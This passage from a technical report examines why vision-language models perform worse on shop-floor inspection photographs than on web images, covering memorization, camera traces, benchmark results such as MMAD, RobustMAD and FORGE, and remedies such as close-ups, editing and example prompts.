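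A web image in a test may also have been in the training data, so the model could recall the caption without judging the picture. The welding researchers explain part of their gap this way. A model that never saw the test picture can still have a weaker advantage if it learned from many pictures in the same style, such as close-ups from manuals.

Mayilvahanan and Wiedemer's team compared image vectors from a CLIP model to measure how similar each test picture was to its closest match in the training data. CLIP recognized 69% of sketches that had a duplicate in that data but only 35% of those without a close match, which might suggest memorization.

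To find out whether the close matches caused the difference, the team removed them and trained CLIP again. For each test picture, they removed every web image that was more similar to it than any image in ImageNet's training set was. For the sketches, they removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training pictures, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ObjectNet, they removed 266,000 pictures, and accuracy barely changed, from 44.0% to 43.7%.

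The pruned training set still contained millions of sketches, so CLIP may have learned to recognize sketches from those. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed sketches as a category. They labeled thousands of web images by hand, trained software to tell ordinary photographs from sketches, paintings and graphics, and used it to select 57 million ordinary photographs. The next table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained on three sets of that size.

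| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary photographs (%) | Accuracy on sketches, paintings and graphics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million of them replaced by sketches, paintings and graphics | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on images in the style when that style was missing from its training data. Removing the style therefore lowered accuracy far more than removing the close matches, which suggests that memorizing individual pictures is not the main reason models do well on web images. However, the welding study used different models, and a popular illustration of porosity may appear on hundreds of pages, which would make it easier to memorize than most pictures.

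An industrial photograph may not count as a different style in this sense. The researchers classed pictures as ordinary photographs if they preserved fine texture, and a welder's phone picture does. Training only on ordinary photographs did not lower scores on tests made of ordinary photographs, including ObjectNet. A phone picture of a weld is therefore probably a much smaller change for a model than a sketch, especially since welders also post phone pictures in online forums. X-ray and thermal images are closer to sketches, because the whole image looks unlike an ordinary photograph.

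Testing a model on pictures from manuals published after its training ended would help show whether memorization or style explains the gap. If the model has memorized individual web images, it should do worse on these pictures than on similar ones from older manuals. If it does equally well on both but worse on phone pictures of the same faults, style is the more likely cause.

### Traces of the camera

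Two photographs of the same weld can look identical to a person and still get different vectors from an encoder, because each camera and each program that saves a picture leaves small traces in the pixels. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested how much information about these traces remains in the vectors of 47 encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the vector alone how someone had compressed, sharpened or resized the picture. Encoders trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, kept the most information. For some of them, the classifier predicted each of the three correctly more than 80% of the time.

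Predicting the camera is harder to test because people use different cameras for different subjects, so the classifier could infer the camera from the subject. To limit this, the researchers covered 95% of each photograph. The classifier still picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time for every CLIP-type encoder, and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing. It did better with the whole picture visible, which suggests that what people photograph is correlated with their camera settings. A model trained on web images could learn such correlations and rely on them where they no longer hold.

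To test whether the traces do harm, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder had to match the two pictures. Some encoders were nearly perfect when the wrong options came from the other type of camera, but at least one of these fell below 85% when the wrong options came from the same type of camera as the query picture. Its vectors placed some pictures closer to a picture of a different object taken with a similar camera than to a picture of the same object taken with another camera.

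This could cause trouble in a plant if an inspector gives a model examples of good parts from the fixed inspection camera and bad parts from a phone. A new phone picture may then look more like the bad examples just because it came from a phone. If every picture comes from the same camera, the camera's traces can't bias the answer.

The experiments with compression and sharpening support this distinction. Accuracy changed substantially when traces of the processing went along with the right or wrong label, but fell only slightly when the test pictures were just processed differently from the training pictures. Saxena and colleagues also found that heavy compression had a tiny effect. A different camera alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between web images and plant photographs.

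The traces of processing and camera that encoders keep may come less from web images than from how developers train on them. Developers train many encoders that learn without captions on copies of pictures with altered colors or added blur, and these encoders keep fewer traces. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP model with such alterations and found that it kept less information about processing and, to a smaller extent, about the camera. They caution that this can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP was trained without heavy alterations and also keeps less information about some kinds of processing.

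A plant can cheaply test whether camera traces are the cause by photographing the same parts with two cameras, under the same light and at the same scale. If the model's answers differ no more between cameras than between two shots from one camera, the traces aren't the problem.

### Web training also makes models more robust

The practical alternative to training on web images has usually been a smaller, more uniform dataset, and models trained on such datasets tend to do worse when the images change. On ImageNetV2, which repeats the ImageNet test with newly collected pictures, most classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 12 points, while CLIP lost 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022).

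Comparing such losses fairly requires some care, because a model that is better on the original test is usually better on the new one as well. Fang and colleagues use "effective robustness", which is the accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy expected from the original score:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies on the original and the new test, and β is the trend among models trained on ImageNet, which predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the original. For example, a classifier that scores 68% on ImageNet should score about 14% on sketches. The CLIP model that Mayilvahanan and Wiedemer's team trained without close matches scored 44.8% on sketches, so its effective robustness was about 31 points.

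Fang and colleagues looked for the source of this advantage by changing one part of the training at a time. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the pictures with that text and another on the same pictures with plain category labels. The two were equally robust, so learning from captions wasn't the source. They also took an encoder trained on 15 million Flickr pictures without the captions and trained it to classify objects. It was almost as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The size of the training set, the wording of the labels and the training objective also made little or no difference. They conclude that the diversity of the pictures was the main cause.

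The follow-up on sketches narrows this conclusion. Much of CLIP's advantage on sketches came from sketches in its training data, but CLIP was also more robust on unfamiliar ordinary photographs when trained only on ordinary web photographs. Those photographs helped a little with sketches too, since models trained on more of them needed fewer sketches to reach a given accuracy.

Web training should therefore help models handle the dim light and cluttered backgrounds of workshops, since many online photographs have them too. It should help less with things that people rarely post. The specialized gauge readers that failed on unfamiliar dials show what can happen without varied training images.

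### From CLIP to a full multimodal model

Many multimodal models build on encoders like those tested in these experiments. LLaVA-1.6 uses a CLIP encoder, and Qwen3-VL's encoder started as SigLIP 2. If such an encoder gives an undercut and a shadow nearly the same vectors, the language model has little information for telling them apart. Findings about what the vectors contain therefore apply fairly well to these multimodal models, at least until further training changes the encoder.

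The accuracy figures apply less well to full multimodal models. In most of these tests, CLIP reduced each picture to a single vector and picked the closest label. A full model processes hundreds of vectors per picture, and its language part has learned from far more than captions. If it has learned from welding texts that an undercut is a groove along the edge of a weld, it may identify one even if it has seen few labeled pictures of undercuts. The number of pictures should then matter less than it does for CLIP, provided the vectors encode the groove.

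Newer encoders have also learned from more images. SigLIP 2 was trained on 25 times as many as the original CLIP. If undercuts make up the same share of both collections, the number of undercuts also grew 25-fold, or 1.4 tenfold steps. At the invented slope of 10 points per step, that would add 14 points. Developers then often train the encoder further as part of the full model. Ramos and colleagues tested encoders without this further training, so their results don't show whether it removes the camera traces.

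Some failures may come from how the models are built rather than from training on web images. Jiang and colleagues point out that most multimodal models encode each picture separately. To compare a part with a defect-free one, the language part of the model can only use the encoder's output, which may already have lost a fine scratch. Training on more plant photographs could help the encoder keep such details, but the model would still encode each picture separately.

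## Is the obstacle the photograph or missing industrial knowledge?

Both are obstacles, but on different tasks. Missing knowledge mostly hurts when a model has to name a defect or apply a standard. Finding and locating a small defect depends more on visual perception, and models miss defects even in sharp, evenly lit pictures. Poor photographs add to the problem, but when researchers blurred or darkened inspection pictures, none of the 11 models tested had its overall score fall by more than 3 percentage points.

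Suppose a model passes a weld that has undercut, a groove beside the bead. The photograph may be too dark to show the groove. The groove may be visible, but the model may fail to perceive it. Or the model may detect a dark line without knowing that it is a fault. Researchers can separate these causes by making one change at a time, such as adjusting the picture quality, marking the fault, or adding a written description of what the fault looks like.

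### Clean inspection pictures are hard too

*MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of models on inspection pictures. It contains 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 pictures, mostly of single products against plain backgrounds, drawn from four public datasets. With each picture, the model also gets a reference image of a defect-free product.

GPT-4o had the highest average in 2024, at 74.9%. AD-Copilot, the specialized model that Jiang and colleagues trained on other industrial pictures, reached 82.3% in March 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of question. The experts were three researchers who work on defect detection.

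| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o | AD-Copilot | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 50.0 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 95.2 |
| What kind of defect is it? | 25.0 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Where is it? | 25.0 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 92.3 |
| What does it look like? | 25.0 | 73.2 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| What could it do to the product? | 25.0 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
| What product is this? | 25.0 | 95.0 | 91.9 | 86.1 |
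| What are the product's parts and functions? | 25.0 | 82.8 | 87.7 | 80.4 |
| Average | 28.6 | 74.9 | 82.3 | 86.7 |

Both models recognized products better than the experts did, and AD-Copilot nearly matched the experts at naming the kind of defect. But it was 21 points behind them at telling whether there was a defect. On pictures like these, neither bad lighting nor unfamiliarity with the product can explain much of that gap.

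The human scores are rough because people answered only 177 questions in total. GPT-4V drafted the questions and people then checked them, so a model that beats the experts at describing defects may do so partly by matching GPT-4V's wording.

*Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026) reports the highest average MMAD score in its own comparison, but its model and several competitors were trained on 20% of MMAD and tested on the rest, so their scores are not comparable with those above.

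### Giving the model what it lacks

MMAD also reports two experiments that come close to separating knowledge from perception. In one, models received a written summary of how each product normally looks and what its possible defects look like. In the other, they received the image with a box drawn around the true defect. Both kinds of help raised the scores of InternVL2-40B, an open model, by the following number of percentage points.

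| Question | Gain from written knowledge | Gain from a box around the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| What kind of defect is it? | 19.5 | 7.1 |
| Where is it? | 3.5 | 21.3 |
| What does it look like? | 7.1 | 5.4 |

Written knowledge helped most with naming the defect, and the box helped most with finding it. Both gains are somewhat inflated, because a list of a product's possible defects rules out some of the wrong options and a box nearly gives away the defect's location.

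Even with the box, the model was right only about 74% of the time on whether there was a defect, although the box should have given away the answer, since a good part has no defect to draw a box around. When the researchers instead described the defect's location and size in writing, the score rose by 24.9 points, to about 89%, so the model seems to have had trouble using the drawn box. The written description improved its naming of defects by only 1.4 points, so being told where a defect is evidently does little to help the model identify what it is.

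Adding written knowledge at test time raised AD-Copilot's average score by only 0.55 points, compared with 5 to 7 for the older models in the MMAD study. AD-Copilot had probably learned most of those facts in training. It still lags far behind people at detecting and locating defects, so more written facts are unlikely to close that gap.

Removing the reference image, by contrast, cut AD-Copilot's F1 for detecting defects from 74 to 36. A picture of a good part also provides a kind of knowledge that is hard to put into words, because it shows what this particular product should look like.

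Closer inspection also helps. In *Inspect Before You Decide*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B judge the whole picture and then list up to three places worth checking. Separate software found those places, and the model compared close-ups of them and of up to 16 other regions with the reference image. It then reconsidered its first answer using up to three of the most informative close-ups. Its average on MMAD rose from 74.5% to 81.4% without further training.

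With the close-ups, the score for naming defects rose by 13.7 points and the score for locating them by 11.3. The model was given no new information about the products, so it must have already known many of the defects but failed to see them in the full picture. The close-ups also gave it many more chances to reach the right answer, so better visibility may not account for the whole gain. Still, the split in the table above is less clear than it looks, because naming a defect also depends on seeing it clearly.

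### How much blur and darkness add

In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of picture quality. They took 410 pictures of 20 kinds of object from MVTec AD and VisA, two of the datasets behind MMAD, and asked the same questions about the original pictures and degraded versions. They added motion blur to half of the pictures and darkened the other half.

The darkening was mild. It changes a pixel value x to

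x′ = 0.6x − 10

so white drops from 255 to 143. A scratch with a value of 120 on metal with a value of 126 ends up at 62 on 66, which is fainter but still there. The blur averages 12 neighboring pixels in one direction. A scratch two pixels wide that runs across that direction keeps only a sixth of its contrast, while a long scratch that runs along it keeps nearly all of it.

The next table shows how many points some of the models lost on the multiple-choice questions. "All questions" also covers recognizing the object and noticing when a question doesn't fit the picture.

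| Model | Original score, all questions (%) | Loss, all questions | Loss, finding defects | Loss, finding defects with a reference image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.0 | 76.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 72.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

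The six small models, with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, lost between 0.8 and 2.4 points overall. Losses were larger on the questions that matter most for inspection. GPT-5 Nano, for example, lost 6.6 points when it had to compare a part with a good one. Gemini 3 Flash lost almost nothing, but even with the original pictures it was wrong about defects roughly one time in seven, either missing them, misdescribing them or calling good parts defective.

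The kind of object made a bigger difference. Arunan and colleagues classed cables, transistors and three types of circuit board as objects that require specialist knowledge. Without a reference image, Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 80.3% of the questions about defects in ordinary objects and 61.3% of those about defects in specialist ones. Its scores were much closer on questions about what the objects were, at 98.0% and 96.3%. The researchers conclude that small models have broad but shallow knowledge of industrial objects.

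That is plausible, but specialist objects may also be harder to see. A circuit board is crowded with small components, and one of the missed defects was a slightly bent pin. The researchers added some of these boards because their defects are fine-grained.

The questions with a reference image offer a partial check. If models do badly on circuit boards because they don't know what a good one looks like, a picture of a good one should narrow the gap. The gap narrowed from 19.1 points to 13.8 for Qwen3-VL-4B, but grew slightly for Gemini 3 Flash, from 12.2 to 13.9. Judging from the percentages, only 80 of the 410 pictures show specialist objects, so a difference this small could be chance.

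The 3.7 points that Qwen3-VL-4B lost to blur and darkness depend on how much the researchers chose to degrade the pictures. With a wider blur or a darker setting, the photograph would have looked like the bigger problem, so comparing that loss with the 19-point gap doesn't show that knowledge matters five times as much as image quality.

RobustMAD also provides little evidence about photographs workers take with phones. It uses public inspection images taken from above, with artificial damage. GPT-5 drafted the questions and 12 graduate-level reviewers spent about 560 hours checking them, but professional inspectors have not yet taken part.

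### The case for missing knowledge

*FORGE* (Jian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that missing industrial knowledge is the main obstacle. It tests 18 models on three tasks. In the sorting task, the model must find the part that doesn't belong in a batch, such as a nut of the wrong size. In the assembly task, it must find the part that doesn't fit with the others. In surface inspection, it must decide whether a part has a crack, cut, dent, deformation or no defect.

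Without examples, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right part in 72.2% of the sorting photographs and 58.1% of the assembly photographs, where guessing would give 25.0% and 29.5%. It got 18.5% right in surface inspection, slightly less than the 20% expected from guessing.

To find out why models fail, Jian and colleagues split the work into locating the parts, comparing them and applying rules about how they fit together. They first tested "visual grounding", the ability to match a label to a place in the picture. Each part had a letter printed on it, and the model had to give the coordinates of a letter or the letter at given coordinates. Gemini 3 Flash was right 98.9% of the time on average. Finding the same part in a second picture was harder, but Gemini still scored 84.3% and GPT-5.2 80.5%.

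Jian and colleagues then removed a part from an assembly, gave the model a list of the required parts with their number and function, and asked it to name the missing one. The best four of the five models were right 75% to 91% of the time on photographs, compared with 23% for guessing. All five had trouble with flat washers. They could tell that a washer was missing but not which one. Since the models had located parts well in the first test, the researchers conclude that they lacked knowledge of how the washers differ.

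That last step is weak because finding a part with a letter on it is much easier than seeing the small gap that distinguishes a spring washer from a flat one. A model could do the first and still miss fine details. The list also included what each part was for, which supplied some of the knowledge the models supposedly lacked.

The scores for the two washers in one of the assemblies point to a simpler explanation.

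| Model | Flat washer missing (%) | Spring washer missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.7 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.3 | 100 |
| Seed 1.6 | 26.7 | 100 |

A model that can't tell the washers apart but usually answers "spring washer" would produce this pattern, so the perfect scores in the right-hand column don't show that the models recognize spring washers. Asking the models in words how the two washers differ, and then showing them a close-up of each, would help settle whether they lack the knowledge or can't see the difference.

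Surface inspection is an even bigger problem for the argument. "Crack" and "dent" are everyday words, and recognizing these defects doesn't require knowing screw sizes. Yet the models did worst on this task, scoring from 8.7% to 28.3% without examples. The grounding test doesn't explain those failures, because it tested whether models could locate whole parts. Jian and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their conclusion, where they name understanding shape as a second gap alongside knowledge.

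The surface task doesn't use photographs either. The researchers scanned real parts in 3D, simulated the defects with software and showed the models three rendered views. A dent in such a rendering may look unlike any dent a model has seen. Two solved examples, together with pictures of defect-free parts, raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 18.5% to 47.1%, so the unfamiliar look of the simulated defects probably caused some of the difficulty.

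Solved examples also helped with photographs, raising the scores of 14 of the 18 models in sorting and 15 in assembly. Pictures of correct assemblies alone helped less reliably, and the researchers take this as further evidence that models do not understand the task. That is a reasonable reading, but a solved example also shows a model which visual details to compare.

### Errors that need no expertise to avoid

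Models make mistakes even on pictures that anyone can understand, which suggests that missing industrial knowledge is not the whole problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, 316 of which came with an image. The questions required no special knowledge. One, for example, asked how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

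One of the language models in the test assigned these causes, and people only spot-checked the labels. A second model arrived at nearly the same share, 72%, and chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

The 73% is a share of errors, not an error rate. Across all 18 models, perception errors affected roughly 12% of the answers to questions with images, and the best models made far fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of all questions correctly. These error rates may be higher than in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

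More reasoning improved perception only slightly. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model got four related questions right on every repeated try. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high raised this rate by 42.4 points on math and other step-by-step tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. This fits the finding that models read gauges no better when they reason for longer.

Other tests of general pictures also find perceptual weaknesses, including *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes a smaller share of its 8,573 failures to perception (53%), and another 41% to failing to infer something that the picture only implies. Perception's share depends heavily on the questions. Kelly and colleagues excluded anything that required expertise, so their finding that models have trouble seeing doesn't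 show that knowledge matters less in a plant.

*M3-AD* (2026) proposes another cause, which is that models don't check their own conclusions. It argues that perception isn't the main bottleneck because models do better on textures such as fabric than on machined parts and electronics. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 87.3% on textures, 73.8% on machined parts and 77.5% on electronics. But flaws are usually easier to see on a uniform surface than among the components of a circuit board, so poor perception would produce the same pattern.

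Self-checking played a smaller role in the paper's own training experiment. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on industrial examples without self-correction raised its balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 74.7%. Adding examples of self-correction raised it to 78.3%, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the ordinary examples.

### A faint mark and knowing what to look for

Reading a gauge depends mostly on perception, since models usually err by misjudging the needle's position. Deciding whether a clearly visible pore is acceptable in an aircraft weld depends mostly on knowing the standard, which a sharper picture wouldn't show. Many inspections, such as checking whether a steelworker is wearing the required gloves, need both perception and knowledge.

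Knowledge matters most when the evidence is faint. Suppose a photograph shows a dark line beside a weld, which could be undercut or just a shadow. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is undercut:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the picture is if the line is undercut than if it is a shadow. It might be 4 for a dark, blurred photograph and 100 for a clear one. Someone who knows little about welding might start with odds of 1 to 50 that the line is undercut. An inspector who knows that undercut forms in exactly that place, and that this welder has had trouble with it, might start with 1 to 2. These illustrative numbers give the following probabilities of undercut.

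| | Poor photograph | Clear photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge | 7% | 67% |
| Good knowledge | 67% | 98% |

Knowledge adds 60 points here when the photograph is poor and 31 when it is clear, so a clear photograph and knowledge can each make up for a lack of the other. No fixed share of errors can be attributed to the photograph, because the effect of improving it depends on the knowledge the model already has.

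Industrial knowledge also guides where to look. *Global Logic and Local Search* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how human inspectors first consult the specifications to learn how a product should be built, then examine particular details. A model without knowledge of where undercut forms may not zoom in on the edge of the weld bead, and may therefore miss a groove that is visible at full size. The error will look like a failure of vision, even though missing knowledge caused it.

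If this account is right, blur and darkness should hurt a model's performance more on objects it knows less about. The RobustMAD results don't show that. When models had to describe defects in their own words, without a reference image, degrading the pictures lowered the average score by 0.14 on a five-point scale for ordinary objects and by 0.09 for specialist ones. But the scores for specialist objects averaged only 2.2 to begin with, which left less room to fall, and the degradation was mild. A better test would use good and bad photographs of the same faults, and give the model a written description of the fault for half of each kind.

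## What narrows the gap?

Close-ups and training on industrial pictures are the best-supported ways to narrow the gap so far. On MMAD, the benchmark of clean inspection photographs, close-ups raised one model's average score by about 7 points, and such training raised another's by 10. Reference images of good parts help some models and hurt others. Showing GPT-4o other welds it had judged correctly improved its results on web images but barely changed its results on shop-floor photographs, so the gap grew.

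A remedy can raise scores on industrial photographs without narrowing the gap if it helps just as much on web images. Only the welding study tested a remedy on both. For the other remedies, the next best check is whether the gain holds for a new product, camera or site. Some researchers tested new products, but none of them measured the effect of changing only the camera or only the site.

### Taking a better photograph

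Retaking the photograph is the only remedy that can add information about the part itself. When the 200 mm weld picture is shrunk for GPT-4o, the half-millimeter pore ends up two or three pixels wide. If the welder moves closer and covers only 50 mm, the pore is still about 10 pixels wide after shrinking, but the same length of weld takes four pictures. A stand that fixes the camera's distance also makes a fault of a given size look about equally big in every picture.

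Low, sideways light makes relief easier to see. If the light arrives at an angle θ above the surface, a ridge of height h casts a shadow of length

h / tan θ

A ridge half a millimeter high casts a 1.4 mm shadow when the lamp is 20 degrees above the surface, but only a 0.3 mm shadow at 60 degrees. In the 50 mm picture, those shadows are about 28 and 6 pixels long. The drawback of the lower lamp is that a shadow beside the bead can look like undercut. A second picture with the lamp on the other side helps distinguish shadows from stains, because only shadows move with the lamp.

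A better view can also remove an error completely. The pressure gauge that someone misread by 0.28 bar from 40 degrees to one side has no perspective error when photographed head-on. Distance is less of a problem for inspection robots with zoom cameras. Narrowing the horizontal field of view from 56 degrees to 2.3, as the robots in one industrial dataset can, magnifies the scene about 26 times:

tan 28° / tan 1.15° ≈ 26

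A dial 30 pixels across would then span almost 800.

Letting the model choose the next view is riskier than using a fixed rule, such as centering the dial and zooming until it fills half the frame. Models often did worse than guessing when they had to work out how a camera had moved between two pictures, so they may also misjudge where it should go.

There is only indirect evidence of how much all this raises accuracy. In RobustMAD, blur and darkness lowered accuracy by up to 3 points, a rough guide to what better capture could recover when images are mildly degraded. The gain should be larger where a fault is currently too small or dark to see, but models still miss many defects in clean pictures.

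### Cropping before the model shrinks the picture

If nobody can retake the photograph, cropping the full-size file may preserve detail that the model would otherwise not receive. A crop a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the weld picture measures 1,008 by 756 pixels, which GPT-4o can accept without shrinking, so the pore stays 10 pixels wide. Cropping a picture that has already been shrunk doesn't restore the lost detail, although enlarging it can still help some models read small details.

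Covering the whole photograph this way takes 16 crops, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If the model wrongly flags 1% of sound crops and the errors are independent, it flags

1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 15%

of sound welds. The method that Chen and colleagues tested on MMAD limits this problem by passing on no more than three close-ups. It needs no training on the products, so a plant could try it on a new one immediately. Google's robotics model also read instruments better when it could zoom and run code, though the test doesn't show how much zooming alone contributed.

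Close-ups fail when the software crops the wrong part of the photograph. They can also cut away the context that makes something a fault. For example, a sharp close-up of a washer may not show that there should have been two. Giving the model the whole picture along with the crops reduces this risk.

### Correcting the picture

Software can also try to repair a bad photograph. In Wu and colleagues' system, StressDART, a model first uses the picture and the question to identify the main visual problem, such as darkness, glare or a small object. An image editor then applies a correction for that problem, such as brightening the scene or recovering a highlight. Finally, a model answers the question using the original picture, the corrected one and the diagnosis. If a problem can't be corrected safely, the system is supposed to keep the original or change it only slightly.

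With Qwen3-VL-4B as both the diagnosing and the answering model, accuracy on RoboStressBench rose from 43.2% to 48.9% when the model got only the corrected picture. Adding the original picture made almost no difference (49.0%).

Editing the pictures raised the score but took about 150 hours of GPU time, or at least 75 seconds per picture even if the researchers edited the entire benchmark. The next larger model in the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 49.7% without any correction. Switching models would be simpler for a plant that can run the larger one.

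It is also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to real photographs. The image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, was one of the two that the researchers used to create the benchmark's artificial pictures, so it may be unusually good at undoing the kind of changes it makes. Wu and colleagues report no separate StressDART score for the real photographs, and the scenes are not industrial.

For inspection, the bigger concern is that the editor might change the evidence. Write y for the true condition of the weld, x for the photograph and x′ for the corrected version. The editor works from x and has no other access to the weld, so

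information(y; x′) ≤ information(y; x)

Correcting a photograph can make its information easier to use, but can't add information about the weld it shows. If glare has hidden a pore, an editor that fills the bright patch with ordinary-looking metal removes the only sign that something was hidden. The editor could just as easily draw a dark speck that looks like a pore. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some correct answers became wrong when editing changed relevant details or the diagnosis missed the actual problem.

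Simple brightening is safer than generative editing because it applies the same rule to every pixel and doesn't invent shapes. It can still clip bright areas to pure white, and it amplifies noise along with the signal. Inspectors should always be able to check the original, and they need a new photograph if an area is hidden.

### Showing the model similar welds

The welding researchers tried to improve the answers through the prompt. Their method, WeldPrompt, adds examples of similar welds that the model has already judged correctly. Khvatskii and colleagues adapted it from a method for medical questions. It works as follows:

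1. The model judges every weld without examples, three times for each use.
2. The software keeps the explanations and verdicts from the runs in which the verdict matched the expert's.
3. A separate image encoder turns every photograph into a vector. For a new weld with vector a, the software finds the five photographs whose vectors b have the highest cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|).
4. The model receives those photographs with the saved explanations and verdicts, then judges the new weld.

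GPT-4o's micro-F1 rose from 0.675 to 0.752 on web images but only from 0.536 to 0.544 on shop-floor photographs. Its macro-F1, which averages the scores for the three uses equally, fell from 0.527 to 0.454 on the shop-floor photographs. The following counts are calculated from the published scores.

| Set and use | Good welds accepted, without examples | Good welds accepted, with examples | Bad welds accepted, without examples | Bad welds accepted, with examples |
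|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop floor, RV and marine | 22 of 43 | 28 of 43 | 10 of 52 | 12 of 52 |
| Shop floor, aircraft | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 3 of 83 | 5 of 83 |
| Shop floor, farm equipment | 18 of 26 | 16 of 26 | 29 of 69 | 25 of 69 |
| Shop floor, total | 45 of 81 | 46 of 81 | 42 of 204 | 42 of 204 |
| Web, RV and marine | 22 of 35 | 23 of 35 | 4 of 23 | 3 of 23 |
| Web, aircraft | 7 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 42 | 4 of 42 |
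| Web, farm equipment | 24 of 41 | 27 of 41 | 4 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Web, total | 53 of 92 | 62 of 92 | 12 of 82 | 11 of 82 |

Across the 285 shop-floor verdicts, adding the examples led to one more correct acceptance and did not change the number of bad welds accepted. The drop in macro-F1 comes mainly from the aircraft welds, where F1 fell from 0.500 to 0.211 because only three fewer good welds and two more bad ones were accepted.

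The base rate can't explain why the gap grew, because the welds were the same with and without examples. When examples were added, balanced accuracy averaged over the three uses rose from 0.69 to 0.77 on web images and fell from 0.66 to 0.63 on shop-floor images, so the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.14. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few welds.

LLaVA-1.6 followed the same pattern. Its micro-F1 rose from 0.481 to 0.610 on web images and fell from 0.210 to 0.187 on shop-floor images, where it no longer accepted any of the good aircraft welds.

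One likely problem is the way the software chooses examples. It measures similarity with a general encoder that takes pictures only 224 pixels wide. At that size, the half-millimeter pore in a 200 mm picture covers about half a pixel. The closest match will tend to be a weld with a similar shape, background or lighting, whether or not it has the same fault. Two photographs taken on the same bench with the same phone may be matched even if one weld is sound and the other is porous. The experiments on camera traces suggest that even the type of camera can influence the match.

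Keeping only correct answers as examples causes a second problem. When GPT-4o was given no examples, its correct majority verdicts on shop-floor welds for aircraft were 80 rejections and five acceptances. If the five matched examples in each prompt were random with respect to quality, about three quarters of the aircraft prompts would contain no example of an acceptable weld. That could make the model more likely to reject welds. This can't be the full explanation, though, because most of the correct aircraft verdicts on web images were also rejections, yet GPT-4o accepted more of the good welds in those images with examples than without.

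Khvatskii and colleagues take the improvement on web images as further evidence that the models rely on memorization. Alternatively, the web searches may have returned several pictures of the same textbook faults, making the five closest matches more useful. The study doesn't report which examples the software picked, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The test also does not show how WeldPrompt would perform at a new site, because the examples for each weld came from the rest of the same set. A new plant would have no examples to draw on until an expert had judged a few dozen of its own welds. It would be sensible to replace the general encoder with one trained to distinguish weld faults and apply it to a close-up of the bead. Including both accepted and rejected welds in every prompt would address the second problem.

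Examples can work better when they match the task closely. In FORGE, the benchmark of sorting and assembly tasks, two solved examples together with pictures of correct parts raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 72.2% to 82.3% on sorting photographs and from 58.1% to 71.5% on assembly photographs. But all those photographs share the same angle and distance, which makes it much easier to find the relevant difference between an example and a test picture.

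### Adding a picture of a good part

A reference image only has to show what the part should look like, and plants usually have plenty of good parts to photograph.

In RobustMAD, the effect of a reference image depended on the model. Arunan and colleagues asked models about defects in pictures shown either alone or with a defect-free picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the original, undamaged pictures.

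| Model | Single picture | With a reference image | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.6 | 84.9 | +8.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 65.4 | 70.9 | +5.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 74.2 | 79.6 | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1 | 86.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.2 | 77.0 | −2.2 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.0 | 76.2 | 73.7 | −2.6 |
| InternVL2-4B | 57.6 | 46.1 | −11.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.5 | 61.3 | −12.2 |

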